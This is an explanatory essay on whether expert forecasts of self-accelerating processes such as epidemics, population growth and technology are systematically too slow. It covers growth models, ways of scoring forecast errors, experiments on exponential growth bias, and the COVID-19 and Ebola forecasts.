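# Are expert forecasts of self-accelerating processes systematically too slow?

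## What self-acceleration is and what counts as a slow forecast

A self-accelerating process is one whose present size or level increases its further growth. A cold spreading through a school is an example. Suppose ten pupils catch it in the first week and twenty in the second. A head teacher who sees that the number rose by ten might expect thirty new cases in the third week. There will probably be forty, because twice as many children are now passing the cold on. By week six, however, a forecast based on continued doubling is too high. It gives 320 new cases, but in a school of 500 only 190 pupils have not yet had the cold.

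Epidemics, the spread of solar panels, the retreat of ice sheets and the development of AI all contain feedback of this kind, and experts publish forecasts of all of them. Are those forecasts too slow as a rule, or only under certain conditions? They may be too slow as a rule, because people who extend a growth curve by eye tend to draw it too flat, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. But forecasts can also overshoot, as in week six at the school. To answer the question, we need to describe how such processes grow, and then define slowness so that a perfect forecaster would not count as slow.

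### The growth equation

One equation covers most of the cases:

dx/dt = r·x^p

In the equation dx/dt = r·x^p, x is the size of the process, such as total infections or installed solar capacity, and dx/dt is the speed at which it grows. The positive constant r sets the pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, r·x^(p−1). The type of growth depends on whether this rate falls, stays constant or rises as x increases.

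Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. The times below assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Exponent | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (linear) | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| p = ½ (slower than exponential) | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| p = 1 (exponential) | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| p = 2 (superexponential) | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

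At p = 0 there is no feedback, so x gains the same amount every month. For p between 0 and 1 the monthly gains get bigger, so the process is self-accelerating, but they shrink as a percentage of x. *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, a paper on epidemic forecasting, gives the solution for this range as x(t) = (r(1−p)t + x₀^(1−p))^(1/(1−p)), where x₀ is the starting size. With p = ½ this is a quadratic curve. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis it bends downwards, while exponential growth makes a straight line.

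Growth with p below 1 is common in real outbreaks. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* lists Ebola, influenza, smallpox, plague, measles and HIV/AIDS among the diseases whose early spread has shown it. *GrowthPredict*, a guide to a forecasting toolbox, explains that Ebola grows this way because it needs close contact and so spreads through a limited circle of people around each patient. A forecaster who assumes p = 1 for such a disease will predict growth that is too fast, even if they measure the first doubling exactly. In the table, the exponential forecast reaches 16 after 48 months, while the process with p = ½ reaches about 7.

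At p = 1 the percentage growth rate is constant and so is the doubling time, which equals ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r.

Above p = 1 something odd happens. The doubling times in the bottom row of the table shrink so quickly that their sum is finite: 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never exceeds 24 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years. In general x reaches infinity at the time

t∗ = x₀^(1−p)/((p−1)·r)

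Economists have a fairly ordinary explanation for how p could exceed 1. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) illustrates it with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises from 4 to 36, a ninefold increase after a fourfold one. Growth accelerates because new technology raises the yield of every other input at once, and it would stop accelerating if technology stayed constant.

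### Why nothing reaches infinity

The best-known forecast built on an exponent above 1 reached its predicted date last month. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* (retold in Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia and found that p was very close to 2. With that exponent, a population always doubles in half the time that remains before t∗, so the doubling time would fall from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

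The population in the autumn of 2026 was around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. Yet Roodman notes that the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in the late 1960s and has since halved. The feedback was weakening for some twenty years before the error in the projected population became plain.

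Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect the infinite population his equation predicted. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek, with the understanding that limits of some kind would inevitably take effect. The biologist Joel Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster left out the possibility of people choosing to have fewer children. That is a fair criticism of the equation, but the paper ends by discussing how to bring the average family down to about two children.

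The equation reaches infinity because it omits any limit on growth. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) starts with a population limited by the number of people the Earth can carry, and lets technology raise that limit as the population grows. If the limit always stays well above the population, the term that represents it can be dropped, leaving dx/dt = r·x^p with p above 1. Without that term, the model cannot represent the population approaching a limit. Johansen and Sornette therefore treat the infinity as an idealisation, useful because it can "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". It is a poor guide to when that change will happen. Their own estimate of the critical date for humanity was 2052, give or take ten years, while a simpler fit to the population data in the same paper gave 2078.

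Roodman names two of the missing limits, delay and the stock of natural resources. Calculus treats growth as infinitely many, infinitely small steps, but inventions take time to spread. Calculated one generation at a time, the toy economy's output goes from 36 to 1,764 in the third generation and stays finite after that. When Roodman added a natural resource that production could deplete, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. Roodman had also fitted a superexponential curve, with random shocks, to 12,000 years of world output. The curve describes the past well and puts the median date at which output becomes infinite at 2047, but growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than it implies. A forecast that uses an exponent estimated from history can be too fast, just as a straight-line forecast can be too slow.

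### Growth towards a ceiling

Where the limit is a fixed ceiling K, the usual model is the logistic curve:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

The new factor, 1 − x/K, is the fraction of the room for growth that remains. When x is 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 99% of what it would be without a ceiling, and when x is half the ceiling, it is 50%. Growth is steepest at that halfway point, the inflection, and then the curve begins to level off. The equation dx/dt = r·x^p·(1 − x/K) combines the feedback exponent with the ceiling, and *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* applies it to an epidemic.

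Early on, the factor is so close to 1 that the ceiling barely affects the data. Suppose a process starts at 1% of the ceiling and would double every month without one. After three months, pure exponential growth would reach 8% of the ceiling, while the logistic curve reaches 7.5%. Few real data series are clean enough to reveal that gap. After six months the figures are 64% and 39%, and after seven they are 128% and 56%. Estimating K itself is even harder, because raising the ceiling tenfold changes the third-month value by only about 6%.

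*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* notes that a logistic curve has three free parameters, so three perfect observations would determine it completely, including its ceiling. Real observations always contain errors, and even small ones lead to very different ceilings. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* makes the same point about data that end early in the curve, and calls it naive to assume endless exponential growth even when the data can't be distinguished from it. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tested the problem on the first COVID-19 wave in Spain. Even after new infections had begun to slow, their model could not determine the position of the peak or whether the measures in force would be enough to turn the epidemic around. They recommend giving probabilities for different outcomes rather than a precise date.

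This ignorance could produce errors in either direction, but fitted curves tend to level off too early. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that forecasters who use S-curves typically place the inflection close to the present, and that early COVID-19 forecasts made this way consistently had outbreaks ending smaller and sooner than they did. The 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects similar cases from solar power and AI. Knowing that all growth ends therefore does little to prevent slow forecasts and may contribute to them.

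### Measuring the error

If a process doubles every 4 months, it doubles six times in 24 months and reaches 64 times its starting level. A forecaster who believes it doubles every 7 months would predict a level of only 2^(24/7), or about 10.8 times the start, at month 24. Expressed as a date instead of a level, the same mistake is an 18-month delay, because the forecaster expects six doublings to take 42 months.

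How slow was that? There are several answers, and they do not behave alike as the forecast reaches further ahead.

| Months ahead | Outcome | Forecast | Error in level | Log error | Error in date | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.89 | 9 months | 1.75 |
| 24 | 64 | 10.8 | 53 | 1.78 | 18 months | 1.75 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 116 | 3,980 | 3.56 | 36 months | 1.75 |

The *error in level* is the outcome minus the forecast. It grows rapidly with the horizon, even though the forecaster's belief about the process is equally wrong in every row. Ranking forecasters by this error also rewards caution about growth, because a forecast that is too high misses by more than one that is too low by the same factor. The forecast of 10.8 for month 24 is too low by a factor of 5.9 and misses by 53. A forecast of 380 would be too high by the same factor but would miss by 316.

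The *log error* is the natural logarithm of outcome divided by forecast, so it is positive when the forecast was too low. The forecasts of 10.8 and 380 miss by the same factor in opposite directions, and their log errors are +1.78 and −1.78. Dividing the log error by the horizon gives the error in the assumed growth rate, here about 7.4 percentage points a month in every row. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* recommends logarithms for both reasons and tests them on forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects predictions from many teams. On the ordinary scale, models were penalized much more for overshooting a peak than for missing an upswing. On the log scale the two penalties were nearly equal, with undershooting penalized slightly more, and the ranking of the models changed noticeably.

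Measuring forecast errors on a logarithmic scale works less well near a ceiling. If the quantity is a percentage that can't exceed 100%, such as an AI system's score on a fixed set of test tasks, a forecast of 50% can be too low by at most a factor of two, however badly the forecaster misjudged the pace.

The *error in date* and the *pace ratio* suit questions about when something will happen. The pace ratio is the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. For a milestone, it is the predicted waiting time divided by the actual one, 42/24 = 1.75 in the example, and a value above 1 means that the forecast was too slow. The ratio stays the same at every horizon, which makes it the most convenient figure for comparing forecasts of different lengths. However, it has no final value for an event that has not happened yet. If a forecaster predicted two years and four have passed, the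 ratio is already below 0.5 and still falling. Leaving out such cases removes late milestones from the sample but keeps early ones, which makes forecasters look slower than they were.

Many forecasters also state an interval, such as a range they give an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Over many questions, the *share of outcomes inside the interval* should be about 80%.

### When a correct forecast looks slow

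Because growth compounds, symmetric uncertainty about the growth rate becomes lopsided uncertainty about the level, which can make even a perfect forecaster look bad. If the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve, the outcome itself is lognormal.

If the true median is 100 and the standard deviation of the logarithm (σ) is 1, an outcome one standard deviation above the median is 272 and an outcome one standard deviation below it is 37. The high outcome is 172 above the median and the low one is only 63 below, so the mean is higher than the median. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times e^(σ²/2), or about 1.65 times the median when σ is 1.

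A forecaster who answers "100" to many such questions gives the correct median, since half the outcomes fall above it and half below. But the outcomes average 165, so a critic who compares averages will report that they beat the forecasts by 65%, even though the average log error is zero. This apparent bias grows with the horizon. If the monthly growth rate is uncertain by about 4 percentage points, σ is 1 after 24 months and 2 after 48, when the mean is 7.4 times the median.

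Conversely, a forecaster who reports the mean, 165, will be too high 69% of the time, with an average log error of −0.5, and so will seem to habitually forecast too fast. A point forecast therefore can't be used to judge whether forecasts are too slow or too fast unless we know whether it is a median or a mean. Medians are the better choice, partly because, unlike means, they convert directly from levels to dates. If the median forecast for month 24 is a 64-fold rise, and the quantity always rises, then the median date for a 64-fold rise is month 24.

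### What makes slowness systematic

A group of forecasters is *systematically slow* if its average log error is clearly positive over questions chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. For questions about dates, its average pace ratio, taken on a log scale, must instead be clearly above 1.

The condition on the choice of questions matters a lot. If the perfect forecaster of the last example answers 100 questions, and a historian afterwards picks the ten processes that grew the most relative to the forecast, the average log error on those ten will be around 1.75, simply because they are the top tenth. The forecaster who mistook a 4-month doubling time for 7 months has almost exactly the same error, so we can't tell the two forecasters apart from a list of famous surprises.

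What counts as "clearly" depends on how related the forecast questions are. With 25 unrelated questions and σ = 1, chance alone moves the average log error by about 0.2 in either direction, so an average of 0.4 would be fairly good evidence of slowness. But forecast questions are seldom unrelated. The errors in 25 forecasts of one epidemic wave, or of one year of AI progress, come mostly from the same chance events. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, chance moves the average by about 0.7 instead of 0.2, and an average of 0.4 is weak evidence.

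Slowness is also distinct from overconfidence, which means stating intervals that are too narrow. A forecaster might have the right median but believe that σ is 0.5 when it is really 1. The stated 80% intervals will then contain only 48% of outcomes, with 26% above and 26% below, so this forecaster is badly overconfident but not slow. A second forecaster has the right σ but sets every median at half its proper value. This forecaster's 80% intervals will contain 70% of outcomes, with 28% above and only 2% below. Someone judging by coverage alone would wrongly identify the first forecaster as the slow one.

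## How people extend growth curves by judgement

People can misjudge a growth curve even when they have all the figures they need. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach roughly 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of the participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct answer. They underestimated steep series the most, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

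People correctly multiplied by a constant factor, but the factor was far too small. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, reported that people typically used less than 0.2 of the true exponent. In the pollution example, using 0.2 of the exponent means multiplying by 1.22 a year, which takes the index from 148 to only about 400 in five years. Even adding the last year's rise five times would give 613.

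Extra data points did not improve the forecasts, as the title of the 1978 paper indicates. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports that the error shrank considerably when growth was inverted and presented as a decreasing series, and that about a quarter of the people who worked from numbers then gave statistically correct answers. For population growth, the inverted series would be square miles per person instead of people per square mile.

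In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested whether people underestimate growth in general by asking 521 people to extend scatterplots. Participants extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy. The results fit a model in which people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, the kind of growth that an exponent of ½ produces.

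### Forecasting COVID-19 cases

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

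Banerjee and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, tested four ways of correcting the error on online participants in India. Everyone saw an unnamed country's case counts for days 0, 5 and 10, which were 338, 1,312 and 4,661. The country was the United States, and the count on day 35 was 556,676. A baseline group forecast day 35 directly, with a bonus for coming within 5%. The other four groups forecast days 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 in turn. One of these groups got no further help, two learned the true figure and their own error after each forecast, and one saw a range from a statistical model before each forecast.

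| Group | Mean forecast for day 35 | Share of the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33,325 | 6% |
| Small steps | 118,844 | 21% |
| Steps and feedback in numbers | 495,668 | 89% |
| Steps and feedback in graphs | 500,233 | 90% |
| Steps and a model's range | 480,460 | 86% |

The comparison with the baseline group is unfairly favorable to feedback, which appears to remove almost all of the bias. By the time the feedback groups forecast day 35, they had seen the true count for day 30, so they were forecasting five days ahead while the baseline group was forecasting 25 days ahead. Even with this advantage, a smaller bias remained when Banerjee and Majumdar averaged over all five forecasts. The improvement from showing people a model's range mainly shows that they will stay close to a model they are given, and they might have stayed just as close to a bad one. The result for small steps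 is the cleanest of the four because those participants had the same information as the baseline group. Their forecasts were more than three times closer to the true figure, although still far too low.

The experiment also shows why an exponential curve isn't always the right answer to an extrapolation task. Cases rose 3.55-fold between days 5 and 10. Someone who expected the same rise in every later five-day period would have forecast 2.6 million cases for day 35, which is 4.7 times too high because American case growth was slowing. The mean intuitive forecast of the small-steps group was too low by the same factor.

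Banerjee and Majumdar tested whether participants forecast low because they expected vaccines or lockdowns to slow the disease. They gave another group a purely mathematical series that grew 2.87-fold at each step, with no mention of a disease. This group's forecasts did not differ significantly from those of the small-steps group, so that expectation does not explain the low forecasts.

The way a chart is drawn also affects people's estimates. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) reports an April 2020 experiment in which 122 volunteers saw graphs of the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Each epidemic's growth rate averaged between 31% and 38% a day and slowed over time. People underestimated most when the vertical axis was linear and ran up to 10,000, as it would on a chart that also showed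 a country with a much larger outbreak. A logarithmic axis brought estimates close to the correct value for the slowest epidemic. For the three fastest, it produced better estimates than the linear axis that ran to 10,000, but mostly no better than a linear axis fitted to the data.

Another remedy is to ask about time. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, had people judge the benefit of measures that slow an epidemic. Most participants drastically underestimated the number of cases avoided. Describing the growth by its doubling time instead of its percentage rate reduced the bias, and when the question was how much time the measures would gain, the median answer was correct. This suggests asking forecasters when a process will reach a given level rather than how high it will be on a given date. Time is easier to judge because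 each doubling takes the same number of days but adds more cases than the last.

People who could use help judging exponential growth may not realise it. Citing Levy and Tasoff (2017), Hutzler and colleagues describe people as overconfident in their poor judgements of such growth. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) tested this directly, with money at stake, and participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy. When the researchers offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic, the amount they would pay had little to do with how much the help would have improved their answers.

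### When growth is random

Most of these tasks used smooth curves, but real growth varies from year to year. In *Hidden skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016) told 127 students in Berlin about assets with a starting price of 100. In each period, the price rose or fell by one of two equally likely percentages. The students had to name the most likely price after 12 periods and could win €20 for a good answer.

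| Change per period | Correct answer | Answer if percentages are added | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 9.89 | 160 | 87% answered too high |
| +40% or −30% | 88.58 | 160 | 70% answered too high |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 178.97 | 160 | 57% answered too low |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 | 89% answered too low |

The first asset seems to gain 5% per period on average, and a person who adds percentages expects it to reach 160. But a rise of 70% and a fall of 60% together multiply the price by 1.7 × 0.4 = 0.68. After six of each, only 9.89 remains. Half of the students answered above 120. In the last row there are no falls, compounding works in the asset's favour, and the same habit of adding leads to answers that are far too low. (In the third row, the share of low answers was not significantly different from half.)

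Exponential growth bias can make forecasts too high as well as too low. People who add growth rates when they should compound them will underestimate a process that grows fast and steadily, but overestimate the median outcome of one whose growth varies widely around a modest average.

Ensthaler and colleagues also asked students in London for the range of likely outcomes. When an asset moved up or down by about 20% in each of 140 periods, the correct median was 30, with a 10% chance of ending below 1.2 and a 10% chance of ending above 746. In each of five rounds, at least 89% of the participants gave a range that was too narrow and at least 79% put the median too high. Seeing one simulated outcome after each round helped them little. In a similar experiment with the +70%/−60% asset, 86% still overestimated the median in the fifth round. A worked calculation over two periods helped much more.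 Feedback seems to work when the series is smooth enough for each new figure to show the growth rate, but a single outcome from a very wide distribution gives almost no information about that distribution.

### Is damping a trend a mistake?

People also tend to expect ordinary trends to weaken. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) found that forecasters underestimated rising trends and overestimated falling ones, a tendency known as trend damping. Harvey and Reimers (2013) argue that damping is an adaptation to a world in which growth usually levels off. They also found that people extended shallow trends, and trends that were already slowing, too steeply, which is the reverse of damping. People might do this if they expected every series to resemble the trends of everyday life, but not if they merely stuck too close to the last data point.

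Statisticians arrived at damping separately. In a damped-trend forecast, the expected gain shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. With a damping factor of 0.8, a series that has just risen by 10 units is forecast to rise by a further 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and never by more than 40 in total. Armstrong (1986), in *Research on Forecasting*, reviewed 25 years of studies and concluded that sophisticated methods of extrapolation had brought negligible gains in accuracy. Armstrong named damping as the one exception, citing evidence from Gardner and McKenzie (1985).

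Whether damping helps with a self-accelerating process depends on how close the process is to its ceiling. Two forecasters each predict the earlier logistic curve three months ahead. The curve starts at 1% of its ceiling and would double every month without one. One forecaster assumes the latest monthly growth rate will continue, and the other multiplies the rate by 0.8 each month. All levels are percentages of the ceiling.

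| Forecast made in | Level then | Outcome three months later | Growth continued | Growth damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 15.4 | 8.6 |
| Month 3 | 7.5 | 39.3 | 53.4 | 30.5 |
| Month 5 | 24.4 | 72.1 | 132 | 80.7 |

The damped forecast made in month 1 is 38% too low, while the undamped one is only 11% too high. By month 3 the two forecasts are wrong by similar factors. In month 5 the damped forecast is much more accurate, and the undamped one is impossible because it exceeds the ceiling. But if the ceiling were ten times higher, the damped forecast from month 5 would be 35% too low and the undamped one 16% too high.

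A habit of damping can therefore be right on average and still fail for self-accelerating processes. The average in Gardner and McKenzie's favour comes from large collections of time series, few of which would have been in the early phase of explosive growth. Armstrong recommends damping but warns in the same review that judgement "may be especially dangerous when dealing with exponential growth" because it is too conservative.

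Adaptation can't be the whole explanation, however. Ensthaler and colleagues told the students that the asset would rise by 10% or 80% in every period, so they had no reason to expect a ceiling, but 89% still estimated too low. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, forecasts for the same epidemic depended on whether it was described by its growth rate or its doubling time, which shouldn't affect a sensible expectation of levelling off. In both cases, people seem to have made a mistake in compounding. When the future growth rate is unknown, people may also reasonably expect a slowdown, and we can't tell from a forecast that is too low how much each contributed.

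### Do experts do better?

Mathematical training helps somewhat. In the scatterplot experiment, participants who knew more mathematics underestimated less. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, a study of how people read graphs of exponential growth, found no difference at first between participants with more and less mathematical education, but the better educated learned more from an intervention. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of the field, notes that the bias occurs even among people with advanced mathematical education.

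The evidence is mixed on whether practical experience helps. Hutzler and colleagues point out that early studies found gross underestimation among political decision makers as well as laypeople. Keren (1983), however, found signs that people extrapolate differently when they have lived with near-exponential growth, such as high inflation.

*How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) comes closest to a direct comparison. In results that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, participants estimated how much growth of 5% a year adds up to over 25 years. The correct answer is 238.64%. About 90% of the estimates were too low, and only 10–15% came within a factor of two. Experts did better than laypeople but still made the error. However, an economist who needed this number at work would calculate it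 exactly with a spreadsheet.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments that asked for quick, intuitive answers, mostly from students and online volunteers. None of the experiments tested professional forecasters who had their usual data, models and logarithmic charts, so they don't show how much of the bias survives in a published forecast. The factor of ten from the pollution experiment is therefore no basis for expecting a similar error from epidemiologists or energy analysts.

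The bias can still affect forecasts made with a model. Cordes and colleagues distinguish arithmetic problems, which a calculator solves, from conceptual ones, which it does not. A model does the compounding correctly, but a person often decides which growth rate to enter, how quickly it should decline and where the ceiling lies. Someone who finds the output absurdly high may also adjust it until it seems intuitively reasonable.

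Armstrong's review gives some reason to worry about that last step. It found that expert opinion was less accurate than objective methods where large changes were expected, and that expertise beyond a minimal level added little to forecasts of change. Armstrong also showed 20 MBA students a sheet of paper folded in half up to eight times and asked how thick it would be after 40 folds. Thirteen said less than a foot, and nobody guessed more than 2,000 miles. Armstrong gave the correct answer as the distance to the moon, but paper a tenth of a millimetre thick would reach about 110,000 kilometres after 40 folds, less than a third of that distance.

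## Why epidemic forecasts miss in both directions

Epidemiologists work with models, current case counts and logarithmic charts, which the volunteers in most growth experiments did not have. They still make large errors in both directions. In the first weeks of COVID-19, American modellers expected about half as many cases as occurred. A US government projection for the 2014 Ebola epidemic was more than 25 times too high.

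### How fast an epidemic grows

An epidemic grows because each case causes further cases. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. If R is 1.5, 100 cases lead to 150, and those lead to 225. If R is below 1, each round of infection is smaller than the last and the epidemic dies out.

The speed also depends on the interval between a case and the cases it causes. With an interval of T days,

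doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R

Small errors in R become large errors in the forecast. *Understanding Ebola*, an overview of the 2014 epidemic, lists three estimates of R for Liberia. The table shows what each estimate would imply if T were 15 days and nothing changed for 150 days, which is ten rounds of infection.

| Estimate of R | Doubling time | Growth in 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 34 days | 22-fold |
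| 1.59 | 22 days | 103-fold |
| 1.83 | 17 days | 421-fold |

The highest estimate of R is only about a third above the lowest, but the resulting forecasts differ by a factor of almost 20. An error in T has a similar effect. If R is 1.59 and the true interval is 12 days instead of 15, cases grow 329-fold instead of 103-fold.

Modellers often understate this uncertainty. The middle estimate matches the one in Althaus (2014), *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*. Its 95% interval ran from 1.57 to 1.60, which excluded the other two estimates. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 studies and found that intervals for R were about 85% narrower when modellers fitted running totals of cases instead of new cases each week. Each running total includes all the earlier ones, so a series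 of totals looks like more independent evidence than it is.

### What slows an epidemic down

R falls as an epidemic spreads, partly because people who have recovered are usually immune. If R starts at 1.5, growth stops once a third of the population is immune, since R is then 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

People also react to an epidemic by avoiding the sick, isolating patients and closing schools, and this can end it long before immunity would. Liberia and Sierra Leone together have more than ten million inhabitants, but the whole Ebola epidemic, which also hit Guinea, produced fewer than 29,000 reported cases. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* points out that the disease died away while the vast majority of people could still have caught it.

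Reactions are harder to forecast than immunity because they depend on decisions nobody has made yet. They can also reverse. When cases fall, people start to meet again and R may climb back above 1, which is one reason COVID-19 came in waves instead of following a single S-curve. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* puts the practical limit of accurate forecasting at around a month, partly because people's contacts change.

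### Too low in early 2020

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, report 13 weekly surveys of infectious-disease modellers in the United States between February and May 2020. Forty-one modellers took part, with 15 to 22 answering each week. At the start of each week they forecast the number of confirmed cases by the week's end, and McAndrew and Reich averaged their probability distributions into a single forecast.

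In the first four surveys, the median of this combined forecast was on average 51% below the outcome. American cases were doubling about every three days in mid-March, according to the counts Banerjee and Majumdar showed their participants, so a forecast of half the true number was only about three days behind. But the modellers were forecasting less than a week ahead.

In the other nine surveys the average error was 2.5%, but misses in opposite directions cancel out in this average. The fifth survey's forecasts, made in mid-March, were far too low. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) report in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* that its 80% interval for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180 cases, and the count reached 33,404. For 29 March the interval ended at 81,500, but the count reached 139,061, which exceeded the highest figures that 15 of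 the 18 modellers had given. However, the combined 90% intervals for the end of the week contained the outcome in all 13 surveys, so the modellers as a group had allowed for faster growth but had not expected it.

Feedback may partly explain the later improvement, since from 9 March onwards the modellers saw how their previous forecasts had done. But American case growth was also slowing by the time the forecasts improved, and slower growth is easier to forecast.

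The modellers also forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. In five surveys between March and May, their combined medians ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. The count at the end of the year was 336,802. Again the full distribution was better than its median. In mid-March, with fewer than 100 deaths so far, the group put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths at almost one half. A computer model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

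British experts did no better on deaths. In April 2020 Recchia and colleagues questioned 140 UK experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 laypeople. Each person gave a best estimate and a range meant to have a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The table shows the median estimates for the end of 2020 and, in brackets, the share of ranges that contained the outcome. The "numerate" group is the 524 laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

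| Question | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

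The experts' median forecast for deaths was too low by a factor of 2.5, and their ranges were far too narrow. Laypeople greatly underestimated the spread of the virus but overestimated how deadly it was. Exponential growth bias could produce this combination, because the number of infections depends on compounding and the death rate does not. But people would also have guessed too low on infections and too high on the death rate if they were thinking of confirmed cases and forgot the many undetected infections.

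This is weaker evidence of slowness than one might expect from the number of participants. Everyone was forecasting the same epidemic, and the outcome for infections is the death toll divided by an estimated death rate, so the four questions overlap. Recchia and colleagues also recruited the experts through social media and asked for quick answers. Forecasting deaths by December also depended more on guessing whether there would be a second wave than on compounding the current growth rate.

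### Too high for Ebola

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases of Ebola. The following month, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* that the two countries would have reported 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if there were no further measures against the disease and people did not change their behaviour. They thought the true number might be 2.5 times the reported number, so they also gave a corrected figure of 1.4 million.

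These figures depend heavily on the doubling time, which was about 20 days for the two countries together. Starting from 2,914 cases, doubling every 20 days gives about 400,000 by 20 January, while doubling every 25 days gives only 150,000.

*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives a final total of 28,610 reported cases across all three affected countries. Comparing this total with the projected 1.4 million exaggerates the error, because the 1.4 million includes unreported cases. The projection for reported cases alone was 550,000. CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015) gives 22,092 reported cases by 25 January, at least 2,569 of them in Guinea, which the projection left out. That leaves at most 19,523 reported cases in the countries the projection covered, so it was at least 28 times the actual number.

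But Meltzer and colleagues had calculated 550,000 cases as what would follow if the response stayed as it was, not as a prediction. They wrote that the high figures would become very unlikely once the measures already under way took effect. They also suggested that projections of this kind should perhaps stop at three months, and 20 January was almost five months after their last data. In one of their other scenarios, 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. Governments and aid organisations stepped in and communities changed their behaviour, so the condition for the high figure never held. We therefore cannot conclude from the low January count alone that the projection was wrong.

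Researchers can test conditional forecasts by asking for one under each policy. On 4 May 2020 McAndrew and Reich asked their modellers how many cases a day Texas would have in mid-June. The combined forecast was 1,358 if the state went on loosening its restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, and the forecast that assumed loosening was 23% too low, while the other was 54% too low.

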